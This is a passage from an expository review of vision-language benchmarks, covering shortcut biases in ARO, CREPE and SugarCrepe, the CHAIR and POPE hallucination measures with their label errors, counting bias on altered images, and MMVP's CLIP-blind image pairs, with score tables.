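| CREPE negation | 31.3 | 66.2 |
| VL-CheckList objects | 87.9 | 82.5 |
| VL-CheckList attributes | 70.4 | 74.0 |
| VL-CheckList relations | 77.0 | 85.7 |

The text-only baselines won on every test except VL-CheckList's objects, because many of the wrong captions make no sense even without the photo. VL-CheckList includes "Sheep is hardwood" and "Empty zebras", ARO has a gray bathtub looking at a white cat, and one of CREPE's wrong captions begins "Right has word another word".

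The test's left and right cases lower Vera's score on ARO relations to 61.7%. If Vera got half of those cases right, as it should with mirrored pairs, it must have gotten about 83% of the others right. NegCLIP, which had the photos, got at most about 86% of the others right. NegCLIP's success on ARO relations is therefore hard to distinguish from that of a model that scores captions by what usually happens in the world.

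The text-only results make high scores weaker evidence that a model understands the image, because a model can reach 80% on several of these tasks by learning which captions sound normal. CLIP still did badly on an easy test, and it evidently used neither the clue in the wording nor the evidence in the photo.

### Repairing the wrong captions

SugarCrepe also uses photos and captions from COCO. Each question has one right and one wrong caption, so random guessing would score about 50%. Hsieh and colleagues built the benchmark in three stages.

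For SugarCrepe, ChatGPT first wrote the wrong captions, with instructions to keep them fluent and logical. It replaced an object, attribute or relation, swapped two objects or two attributes, or added an object or attribute that is not in the photo. For a photo of a woman behind a fence looking at an elephant, the older method of swapping nouns gives "A fence standing behind a woman looking at an elephant". ChatGPT wrote "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman", which could describe a real photo. Hsieh and colleagues left out shuffled captions, which are rarely fluent, and negated ones, because the word "no" or "not" marks them as wrong.

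Second, people compared the new captions with the photos and removed any that were true. If a caption mentions "a man and a child" and ChatGPT changes "child" to "girl", the result may still be correct.

The third stage, adversarial refinement, removes questions until the two text-only baselines do no better than chance. For each candidate question $i$ with right caption $T_i^p$ and wrong caption $T_i^n$, Hsieh and colleagues compute two gaps,

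$$g_i^{(1)} = M_1(T_i^p) - M_1(T_i^n), \qquad g_i^{(2)} = M_2(T_i^p) - M_2(T_i^n),$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the scores from the plausibility model and the grammar model. A positive gap means that the model prefers the right caption. Both gaps lie between −1 and 1, so every candidate is a point in a square. The procedure divides the square into 100 × 100 cells and pairs each cell with its mirror image on the opposite side of the center. It then keeps equally many candidates from both.

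Suppose 30 candidates fall in the cell where the plausibility gap is between 0.02 and 0.04 and the grammar gap is between −0.06 and −0.04. The mirror cell, where the signs are reversed, has 12. The procedure keeps all 12 and a random 12 of the 30, and discards the rest. Before this step, the plausibility model would have picked the right caption in 30 of the 42 cases (71%) and the grammar model in 12 (29%). Afterwards, each model is right in 12 of 24. If the mirror cell is empty, the procedure discards every candidate in the cell. This removes wrong captions so absurd that no right caption ever looks equally bad.

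The final benchmark has 7,512 questions, and both text-only baselines score between 49% and 50% on every question type. People score between 97% and 100%. The best of the 17 CLIP versions nearly matches people on replaced objects (96.9%), but no version scores above 67.5% on swapped objects or 74.9% on swapped attributes.

Hsieh and colleagues then tested NegCLIP again. For comparison they generated old-style wrong captions for COCO's captions, mostly with CREPE's code, so that the two tests differ mainly in how the wrong captions came about. These are the results on swapped captions:

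| | Old-style swaps | SugarCrepe swaps |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.6 | 63.3 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on COCO | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| NegCLIP | 94.4 | 75.3 |
| People | 100 | 99.5 |

NegCLIP scored within six points of people on the old captions, but on SugarCrepe it scored 24 points below them and only 4.5 points above ordinary fine-tuning. People found the two sets about equally easy, so SugarCrepe's questions are not simply harder to understand.

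Hsieh and colleagues conclude that NegCLIP had mainly learned to recognize the artifacts of rule-made captions. Further evidence comes from a model they trained with negated captions as hard negatives. It scored 99.5% on old-style negated captions but 68.9% on old-style swaps, the same as a model trained without hard negatives.

### The shortcuts that refinement missed

Refinement balances the scores of two particular models, so a third model could still use another clue. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledged that the two biases they had identified might not be the only ones. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) looked for others in 17 benchmarks, including SugarCrepe, in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*.

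One clue is length. They gave the captions to LLaMA2-13B, a text-only language model, and picked the caption to which it gave the higher probability. The log-probability of a caption $C$ with words (strictly, tokens) $c_1, c_2, \dots$ is

$$\log P(C)=\sum_i \log P(c_i\mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1}).$$

Every term is negative, so each additional word lowers the total. Where ChatGPT has added an object, for example "and a squirrel", the wrong caption is longer and nearly always less probable. Choosing the more probable caption was enough to get 92% of these cases right. Dividing the total by the number of words lowers accuracy to 16%, but this doesn't remove the clue, because choosing the caption that is *less* probable per word would be right 84% of the time.

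Another clue is style. People wrote COCO's right captions, while ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones. Udandarao and colleagues trained a captioning model on a large set of web images and captions, fine-tuned it on COCO, and at test time gave it only the two captions. The table compares it with CLIP by type of wrong caption:

| How the wrong caption differs | CLIP | Captioning model without the image |
|---|---|---|
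| Object replaced | 90.9 | 71.6 |
| Attribute replaced | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Relation replaced | 69.2 | 81.6 |
| Objects swapped | 61.4 | 74.4 |
| Attributes swapped | 64.0 | 78.4 |
| Object added | 77.2 | 97.8 |
| Attribute added | 68.2 | 99.3 |
| Average | 72.9 | 82.4 |

Fine-tuning on COCO helped the captioning model recognize the style of COCO captions, but even without it the model averaged 79.0, six points above CLIP. The advantage was almost complete for added words and substantial for swaps, where CLIP had looked weakest. CLIP was clearly better only on replaced objects, where a model needs to know which things are in the photo.

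Udandarao and colleagues also tested the filter directly. The grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues had used averaged 52.7%, close to chance, as intended. Two models built on the same small network, but trained to recognize paraphrases or duplicate questions, averaged 67.8% and 68.5%. Flan-T5-XL, a larger language model, got 79.5%. Filtering against one text-only model evidently does little to keep even closely related ones from beating chance.

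They recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same source, using several of each, and making the model match several images with several captions, as Winoground does. This matching removes text-only shortcuts because a model that ignores the images fails every set.

### SugarCrepe++: two right captions

A year earlier, *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) added a second right caption to SugarCrepe's questions, with the same meaning as the first but different words. For a photo captioned "A tractor and two boats beside the water", the second right caption describes a couple of boats and a tractor next to the water. The wrong caption puts them "far from the water", but it shares more words with the first right caption than the second right caption does.

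The language model Mistral 7B wrote the new captions, and two experts corrected them. Dumpala and colleagues dropped the added-word questions, which left 4,757. A model passes a question only if both right captions score higher than the wrong one. A model that scored captions at random would pass 33% of the time.

The stricter rule changes the ranking of models. On swapped attributes, X-VLM beat CLIP by 74.0 to 65.0 on SugarCrepe but lost by 36.5 to 45.2 on SugarCrepe++. The lower chance level explains some of the drop, but it affects both models equally. X-VLM was probably relying more than CLIP on which words the caption contained. NegCLIP improved on CLIP in four of the five types, but on replaced relations it went from four points ahead of CLIP on SugarCrepe to four points behind on SugarCrepe++.

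Dumpala and colleagues also tested the text encoders alone, by checking whether the two right captions were closer to each other than either was to the wrong one. When the wrong caption swapped objects, this was true for CLIP only 19.7% of the time, below the chance level of 33%. So CLIP's text encoder usually places a sentence nearer to a version with the opposite meaning than to its own paraphrase, as expected of a bag-of-words model.

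In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (2024), Dumpala and colleagues gave GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, the photo and all three captions and asked which one did not match. The GPT-4o column below averages three orders of the captions:

| How the wrong caption differs | People | CLIP | NegCLIP | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped | 100 | 45.2 | 55.3 | 67.8 |
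| Attributes swapped | 96.7 | 45.2 | 58.0 | 82.8 |
| Object replaced | 100 | 86.8 | 89.5 | 94.0 |
| Attribute replaced | 100 | 65.6 | 69.4 | 90.9 |
| Relation replaced | 100 | 56.3 | 52.3 | 80.6 |

GPT-4o did much better than the CLIP-type models but was still weak on swapped objects. Its results also depended on how the prompt was worded. When the prompt allowed "none" as a fourth answer, its score on swapped objects fell to between 45% and 54%, depending on the order of the captions.

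Showing all three captions together creates a new shortcut, though, because two of them mean the same thing and the third must be the wrong one. Four graduate students who tried this without the photos were right between 93% and 98% of the time. CLIP can't use this shortcut because it scores each caption separately, but a multimodal language model can. This makes GPT-4o's score on swapped objects more striking, since it could have found the wrong caption by reading the three sentences carefully, without the photo.

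### Scores in 2025 and 2026

ARO's word-order tests had stopped being informative for multimodal language models by 2023, when Herzig and colleagues listed scores of 97.5% to 99.4% for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. The same two models had Winoground group scores of 13.0 and 9.5, below chance. A language model has read enough text to recognize a scrambled sentence without seeing the photo.

SugarCrepe has gone the same way. *COCO-Tree* (2025), which tested seven vision-language models, calls performance on it "already extremely high". Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMCLIP*, turned each question into a choice between captions A and B and asked it twice, with the right caption first and then second. The averages for small open models are:

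| Model | Right caption first | Right caption second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6 | 74.3 | 85.0 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 94.2 | 89.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 88.5 | 96.0 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 94.0 | 95.0 | 94.5 |

LLaVA-1.6 is strongly biased toward answer A. If the answers had always appeared in the same order, this bias would have looked like skill or a lack of it. Qwen3.5-2B, the newest Qwen model in the table, leans toward B.

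Kim and colleagues also tested versions of such models that developers had retrained to output a single embedding for an image or a text, as CLIP does. Qwen3-VL-2B's score fell from 94.5 to 83.0 in this form, and Qwen2-VL-2B's fell from 92.2 to 72.7. They conclude that this kind of training weakens a model's grasp of how words combine, which agrees with Pham and colleagues' explanation for CLIP. But the original models also see both captions together and can compare how natural they sound, while the embedding models score each caption separately. Some of the gap may therefore come from the text-only shortcuts that Udandarao and colleagues found.

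Researchers still use both benchmarks to test CLIP-type models, which remain in wide use for search. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) uses ARO and SugarCrepe together with a newer test of whether a model tolerates rewordings that keep the meaning. Kim and colleagues trained CLIP-type models from scratch on a small dataset of captioned web images. Plain CLIP scored 59.7 on SugarCrepe, and NegCLIP's hard negatives raised this only to 62.4. Training the small model to imitate the internal vectors of a multimodal language model raised it to 72.1.

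The scores above 90 are harder to interpret. Qwen3-VL-2B scored 94.5, twelve points higher than the best text-only result of 82.4, so it almost certainly uses the photos for some questions. It is unclear how many, because a language model from 2025 probably picks up more clues from the captions than the older text-only baselines did. Running Qwen3-VL-2B on the same questions without the photos would show how much it relies on them, but Kim and colleagues did not include that test in their comparison.

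## POPE and altered pictures: answering from expectation instead of the image

Models could often get ARO and SugarCrepe questions right by guessing what is usual, but this fails on questions whose usual answer is wrong for the image. Older tests that use such questions check for object hallucination, where a model reports an object that is not in the image. Newer ones alter a picture of something familiar, for example by giving a chicken a third leg, and ask the model to count.

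### Counting invented objects in captions

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), a measure from 2018, counts the objects that a model invents when it describes a photo. Software checks every object named in the caption against a list of objects that people labelled in the photo. CHAIR has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I=\frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_S=\frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

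Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, applied CHAIR to five multimodal language models of that year. They used two instructions that mean nearly the same thing, one asking for "a short caption" and the other for "a brief description" (CHAIR in percent):

| Model | CHAIR_I, caption | CHAIR_I, description | CHAIR_S, caption | CHAIR_S, description | Length, caption | Length, description |
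|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 14.8 | 30.2 | 25.4 | 76.8 | 35.8 | 98.5 |
| LLaVA | 10.5 | 18.8 | 32.7 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 90.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.1 | 18.2 | 15.0 | 36.2 | 11.6 | 45.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 116.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 8.5 | 7.5 |

The rewording roughly doubled LLaVA's CHAIR values and tripled the share of mPLUG-Owl's captions that contained an invented object. It also reversed the ranking of LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT on CHAIR_I.

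Length is probably the main reason. If each object a model names has a 10% chance of being invented, a caption with three objects contains an invented one 27% of the time, and a caption with eight objects does 57% of the time. CHAIR_I doesn't grow with length like this, but it rose too, so the objects the models added in their longer texts were invented more often than the rest. InstructBLIP wrote about eight words under either instruction, and its values barely changed.

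Researchers still use CHAIR, though a model can improve its score by describing less. In *Generate, but Verify*, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) trained models to flag doubtful phrases while writing, then go back and rewrite them. The strictest setting of this method reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions containing an invented object from 50.0% to 13.6%. But on a second benchmark, AMBER, the score for how much of the image the descriptions covered fell from 51.0 to 26.9.

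### POPE: one yes-or-no question per object

To avoid the problems with free text, Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They wrote six questions for each of 500 COCO photos, three about objects in the photo and three about objects that are absent. COCO's annotators looked for 80 kinds of object in every photo, so any of these they did not label should be absent.

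POPE has three sets of 3,000 questions. All three share the same 1,500 questions about present objects and differ in how the program picks the absent ones:

- In the random set, it draws them at random from the kinds that are not in the photo.
- In the popular set, it takes the kinds that are most frequent in the whole dataset.
- In the adversarial set, it takes the kinds that most often appear together with the objects in the photo. For a photo of a dining table without chairs, it might ask about a chair.

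Four counts determine the scores. A yes is a true positive (TP) if the object is there and a false positive (FP) if it isn't. A no is a true negative (TN) if the object is absent and a false negative (FN) if it is present. Accuracy is the share of right answers, and the other measures are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

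Li and colleagues treat F1 as the main measure and also report the share of yes answers. The share matters because a model can raise its F1 by saying yes more often. A model that always says yes gets 1,500 true and 1,500 false positives, so its accuracy and precision are 50% and its recall is 100%. Its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 66.7%. A coin flip is also right half the time but has an F1 of 50%.

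Here are the five models on the adversarial set, with their accuracy on the random set for comparison:

| Model | Accuracy, random set | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.3 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 99.3 | 66.8 | 98.7 |
| LLaVA | 54.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 67.0 | 99.1 |
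| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8 | 66.6 | 62.5 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 66.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 88.7 | 74.4 | 67.7 | 93.3 | 78.5 | 69.0 |

MultiModal-GPT, mPLUG-Owl and LLaVA answered yes to more than 95% of the questions in every set. On the adversarial set, LLaVA answered no to only 25 of the 1,500 questions about absent objects. It had more likely learned to agree with whatever a question suggested than seen the other 1,475 objects in the photos, since fewer than a fifth of the objects it named in its own descriptions were invented. We can therefore learn little about its perception from its POPE score.

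For models with a better balance of yes and no answers, the answers do match what the models write unprompted. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445 and mentioned five.

Li and colleagues also argue that POPE scores are more stable than CHAIR scores when the prompt wording changes. Across four wordings of each prompt on LLaVA, CHAIR_I ranged from 10.5 to 18.8, while POPE's F1 ranged only from 66.7 to 68.7. This is weak evidence because LLaVA said yes almost every time, and a model that always said yes would have an F1 of 66.7 under any wording.

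### Which objects models invent

Li and colleagues based the popular and adversarial sets on their finding that models writing captions tend to invent objects that are common or that often appear with objects in the picture. Depending on the model, 42% to 55% of the invented objects in an image belonged to the ten most frequent of COCO's 80 kinds. In photos with a dining table, 56% to 66% were among the ten kinds that appear most often with dining tables. If models picked invented objects at random from the 80 kinds, any ten kinds would account for about 12.5%.

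POPE shows the same pattern. InstructBLIP's scores imply that it wrongly said yes to about 16% of the absent objects in the random set and 45% in the adversarial set. If its errors did not depend on which objects it was asked about, the two rates would be the same.

Li and colleagues attribute the models' tendency to name absent objects to their training data. Most of the image instructions for these models came from COCO, where certain objects often appear together. A dining table in the photo then makes "chair" a likely word even when no chair is visible. The language model may also contribute, since tables and chairs go together in ordinary text. The experiments can't separate the two sources, because the object counts come only from COCO.

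### Errors in the answer key

POPE takes its correct answers from COCO's labels, and many of these are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all 500 photos and agree on each answer. Among the questions that POPE marks as yes, the answer was wrong for 9.3% and ambiguous for another 13.8%. COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, and parsley on a plate as broccoli. An ambiguous question might ask about a bear when the photo shows a teddy bear.

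The questions about absent objects had fewer errors, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. The shares were higher in the adversarial set, at 2.2% and 7.3%, probably because an object that usually appears in such scenes is more likely to be present but unnoticed. These shares are far too small to explain InstructBLIP's 45%.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored 17 open models again. The table shows some of them, with F1 averaged over the three sets and the model's rank in brackets:

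| Model | Share of yes on POPE | F1 on POPE | F1 on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0 | 90.1 (1st) | 91.3 (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0 | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8 | 89.7 (4th) | 91.1 (12th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7 | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2 | 87.4 (14th) | 92.9 (4th) |

The models that rose say yes less often. When COCO wrongly lists a laptop in an image, a model loses a point for correctly saying no and gains one for saying yes. One in every eleven questions about objects labeled present had such an error, so the old labels favored models that say yes too readily.

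The label errors also limit how high anyone can score. Under the original labels, a person who gave the corrected answer to every question and disagreed with COCO on half of the ambiguous ones would score about 91% on the random set, 90% on the popular set and 89% on the adversarial set. In *SpecLook*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report that Qwen3-VL-2B scores 92.1%, 89.1% and 87.6%. The original POPE can therefore show almost no difference between good models. Neuhaus and Hein point out that correcting the labels helps only a little, because many models then get more than 90% of both kinds of question right. They recommend adding harder tests such as DASH-B, which follows POPE's design but has more difficult absent objects.

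Ding and Zhang also report results for DeepEyes-7B, a model that can zoom in on parts of an image. Zooming lowered its score on the adversarial set from 87.3% to 81.8% but raised its score on the random set from 89.5% to 92.1%. They observe that close-ups help with small objects but tend to make models report objects that aren't there.

POPE is still a standard test for methods meant to reduce hallucination. The best method compared in *SAKED* (2026) reached an average F1 of 85.0, but all 17 of Neuhaus and Hein's models scored higher on POPE without any such method. Labels also differ between papers, so scores are not always comparable. *Mask What Matters* (2026), for example, uses the corrected labels for the COCO part of a larger POPE with 27,000 questions from three image collections.

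*H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) extended the yes-or-no format to color, material and shape. On the random set, InstructBLIP answered 85.8% of object questions and 72.2% of attribute questions correctly, while a newer LLaVA scored 80.9% and 66.6%. The tendency to say yes disappeared on attributes, where InstructBLIP said yes only 37% of the time, so a general tendency to agree can't fully explain the yes answers about objects.

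The H-POPE questions that look hardest pair an object with an attribute of something else in the same photo. If a photo shows a green tree and a road sign of another color, the question is whether the sign is green. InstructBLIP's attribute score fell to 64.1% on this set, but LLaVA did no worse than on questions about attributes that often go together. Some labels are also debatable. One model was marked wrong for saying that a fence was made of metal and not of iron.

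### Altered pictures of familiar things

POPE's questions name an object and so suggest an answer. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead asked neutral questions about altered pictures. They changed one detail of a well-known subject and asked the model to count. For a puma with five legs, for example, the questions were "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal."

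The image generators Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o altered the photos of animals and logos, and people discarded any pictures that were unclear. Programs drew the flags, boards, illusions and grids. The benchmark has 1,392 pictures, counting each one at three sizes. Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from 2025. The table gives the five models' average accuracy and their bias rate, which is how often they gave the answer that would be usual for the subject:

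| Subject | What changed | Pictures | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | one extra leg | 273 | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Car and shoe logos | an element, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 207 | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| National flags | one star or stripe more or fewer | 120 | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | one piece missing or replaced | 144 | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | one row or column more or fewer | 84 | 2.26 | 93.45 |
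| Optical illusions | half are altered so that the right answer reverses | 396 | 50.87 | 49.05 |
| Grids of dots or tally marks | one cell breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.44 | 43.45 |
| Average | | | 17.05 | 75.70 |

The models had answered every question correctly on 66 unaltered pictures. This shows that they could recognize the subjects, but not that they could count, because a model that recognizes a puma can answer "four legs" from its training, without counting.

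Even the 17.05% average overstates the models' performance, because it includes yes-or-no questions about illusions, on which guessing scores 50%. The average for the other six subjects is 11.4%. On the illusions, the models answered correctly for 78.0% of the originals and 23.7% of the altered versions. For example, they apparently recognized the Ebbinghaus illusion and gave its textbook answer, that the two circles are equal, even when one was larger.

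Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so the models could not have memorized them. The number of marks in each cell follows a regular pattern, but one cell has one mark too many or too few, or a different shape. The models often gave the number that fit the pattern of the surrounding cells, so an expectation can also come from the image itself.

Vo and colleagues tried several ways to make the models look more carefully:

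- They told the models not to rely on prior knowledge and to answer only from what is visible. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 points.
- They asked the models to double-check their answers, which added 2.7 points.
- They asked the models to locate each leg before counting. Accuracy on animals rose from 2.1% to 2.8%.
- They showed the original and the altered animal side by side and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The models correctly said no only 11.8% of the time, where a coin flip would be right half the time.

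Writing the subject's name above the picture, for example "Adidas", lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Removing the background had the largest effect, raising accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%. To do this, Vo and colleagues cut the animal or logo out of its background, or redrew a flag or board so that it no longer looked like the familiar one.

Bigger models did not do better. Qwen2.5-VL gave the usual answer 52.6% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 67.9% with 72 billion. Vo and colleagues suggest that models with more knowledge have stronger expectations. They added two newer models, Grok-4, which scored 17.7%, and GPT-5, which scored 30.7%. GPT-5's gain came largely from chess pieces, where it scored 84.7%, and it scored only 4.8% on animals. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

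People have no trouble with the animals if they get enough time. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people ten animals each, five of them altered, for between 0.2 and 2 seconds:

| Viewing time | Accuracy on altered animals | Accuracy on originals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.0 | 93.3 |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.0 | 98.8 |
| 1 second | 82.9 | 97.9 |
| 2 seconds | 93.8 | 100.0 |
| The five models | 2.1 | 100.0 |

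With only 0.2 seconds to look, people gave the usual number 34% of the time, so they also fall back on expectation when rushed. The comparison slightly favors people, because someone who has seen one five-legged dog will watch for the next, while the models saw each picture on its own. That advantage can't explain a 90-point gap. But there is no human baseline for the other six subjects. Counting the lines on a Go board that has 18 or 20 instead of 19 is tedious, and people would probably make mistakes too.

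### Failing to see or failing to use what is seen

Vo and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder detects the change and that the language model overrides it with memorized knowledge.

The most direct evidence is a probe. Vo and colleagues made 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs and applied probes to a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, at three points: the vision encoder's output, the output of the connector and the last layer of the language model. They did the same with plain drawings of four or five rectangles, for which no number is usual (accuracy in percent):

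| | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder's output | 95.3 | 99.4 |
| Probe after the connector | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| The model's own answer | 49.7 | 65.5 |

The model said "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although a probe could tell the two kinds apart even in its last layer.

I see two weaknesses in this evidence.

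Only the pictures of five-legged animals are edited, so a probe might pick up traces of the editing instead of the extra leg. Memorized knowledge cannot explain the model's errors on the rectangles. The probe on the last layer was always right, but the model's own answers were right only 65.5% of the time, so this model also has trouble turning visual information into a number when it has no expectation to rely on.

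The background experiment supports the same conclusion. Removing the background lowered the bias rate by 40.6 points but raised accuracy by only 21.1, so other wrong answers replaced about half of the usual answers that disappeared. The enlarged or simplified pictures may also have been easier to read, although size alone had little effect on accuracy, which was 15.4% at the smallest size and 18.3% at the largest.

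Telling a model that a picture is odd separates errors of expectation from errors of counting even more clearly. Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, with labels described as verified, and hinted that the animal being tested had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, so much of its failure came from expectation. With the same help, o4-mini gave the usual number only 13.0% of the time, down from 97.3%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3% because it still usually miscounted the legs.

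Another way to test whether an answer depends on the image is to hide the relevant part. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, gray out the 30% of the image that the model attends to most and measure how far the probability of its answer falls. A small drop suggests that the answer came from a language prior. They combine this drop with a measure of how the model's attention shifts between layers to predict which answers are hallucinated. On captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the detector ranked a hallucinated object as more suspect than a real one 82.6% of the time, against 74.2% for the best earlier method. On POPE it scored 82.5%, barely more than the 80.8% from using the model's own uncertainty.

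Models trained to point at objects do much better on the altered animals. Moondream, with only 2 billion parameters, got 74.4% of them right by marking each leg and counting the marks. Molmo-72B got 90.1% right when it pointed first, but it pointed for only about half of the benchmark's questions. People get close to that score in two seconds.

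## MMVP: pairs of images that the vision encoder confuses

Vo and colleagues blamed the language model for the miscounted legs because a probe could find the fifth leg in the vision encoder's output. By contrast, Tong, Liu and colleagues suspected that the encoder often loses a detail before the language model can use it. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, they searched for photos that CLIP's vision encoder confuses, then asked multimodal language models about them. The resulting benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 300 questions.

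### Finding the pairs

A large photo collection contains too many pairs for people to check by hand, so Tong and colleagues used a program to judge whether two photos look different. They chose DINOv2, a vision encoder that Meta trained on images without captions. CLIP is trained to match photos with their captions, which seldom mention details such as which way a dog faces, so its training can lead it to discard those details. DINOv2's training doesn't have this bias.

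They embedded photos from two collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, with both encoders and kept a pair of photos $I_1, I_2$ if

$$\cos_{\text{CLIP}}(I_1,I_2)>0.95\quad\text{and}\quad\cos_{\text{DINOv2}}(I_1,I_2)<0.6.$$

The two vectors are then less than 18 degrees apart for CLIP but more than 53 degrees apart for DINOv2. Tong and colleagues call two such images a CLIP-blind pair.

Researchers inspected the pairs by hand, found a visible difference between the two images that CLIP had not captured, and wrote a plain question about it, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The benchmark has 150 pairs. Both images in a pair have the same question and the same two options, but the correct answer is different for each image.

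MMVP includes a pair of images only because one CLIP model, ViT-L/14, confused the two. The scores therefore don't show how often a model fails on ordinary photos, and the test is probably harder for that CLIP model than for encoders that weren't used to select the pairs.

### Scoring by pairs

A pair counts only if both answers are right, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that ignores the images gives the same answer to both questions in a pair, so it scores zero despite getting half of the questions right.

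Park, Jung and Kang (2026) got almost exactly this result in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*. They took models that do part of their reasoning in internal vectors instead of words, and let the image influence the answer only through those vectors. One of the models, LVR-7B, then got 50.0% of the questions right but only 0.7% of the pairs (one of 150). Guessing could explain the score on individual questions, but the pair score shows that the photo had almost no effect on the answer.

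When Tong and colleagues ran the benchmark in late 2023, GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs right, LLaVA-1.5 24.7% and the original LLaVA 6.0%. Guessing would get 25% right on average, so LLaVA-1.5 did no better than chance. GPT-4V and Google's Gemini beat chance, while Bard, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 did not. The original LLaVA must usually have given the same answer to both photos in a pair.

Four people took the same test and answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Tong and colleagues report this figure alongside the models' scores, but those scores are the percentage of pairs in which both questions were answered correctly. Scored by pairs, people would get between 91.4%, if every error fell in a different pair, and 95.7%, if the errors always came two to a pair. The gap to GPT-4V was therefore at least 52 points.

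A few of the human errors may have come from mistakes in the answer key. lmms-lab-eval's *MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) Benchmark*, a corrected copy of the dataset, fixes two pairs whose answers were swapped. One pair is about whether an elephant's tusks are long or short, and the other is about whether an elderly person is standing or sitting. Under the old key, someone who answered all 300 questions correctly would have scored 98.7%.

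### Nine patterns and a test for CLIP-type models

Tong and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questions and answer options and asked what kinds of visual detail the encoder struggled with. GPT-4 came up with nine patterns. The team then built MMVP-VLM, a companion test for CLIP-type models with 15 pairs of photos for each pattern. Each photo has a short description in place of the question. A model passes a pair if it matches both descriptions to the right photos.

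They tested ten CLIP-type models. The table shows the CLIP model that had served to find the pairs, the largest model (EVA-02, with about 5 billion parameters to CLIP's 0.43 billion), and the best score that any of the ten reached:

| Pattern | Example of what it covers | CLIP | EVA-02 | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | which way a duck faces | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
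| Presence of specific features | whether some element is there | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| State and condition | whether a flag is blowing in the wind | 20.0 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Quantity and count | how many objects there are | 20.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| Position and relation | where one object is relative to another | 13.3 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| Color and appearance | the color of an object | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
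| Structure and physical characteristics | the physical features of an object | 20.0 | 26.7 | 46.7 |
| Text | words or symbols in the photo | 6.7 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | where the camera was | 13.3 | 33.3 | 53.3 |
| Average | | 19.3 | 33.3 | 39.3 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that larger networks and more training data helped with only two of the nine patterns, color and state, and that every CLIP-type model still does poorly on the other seven.

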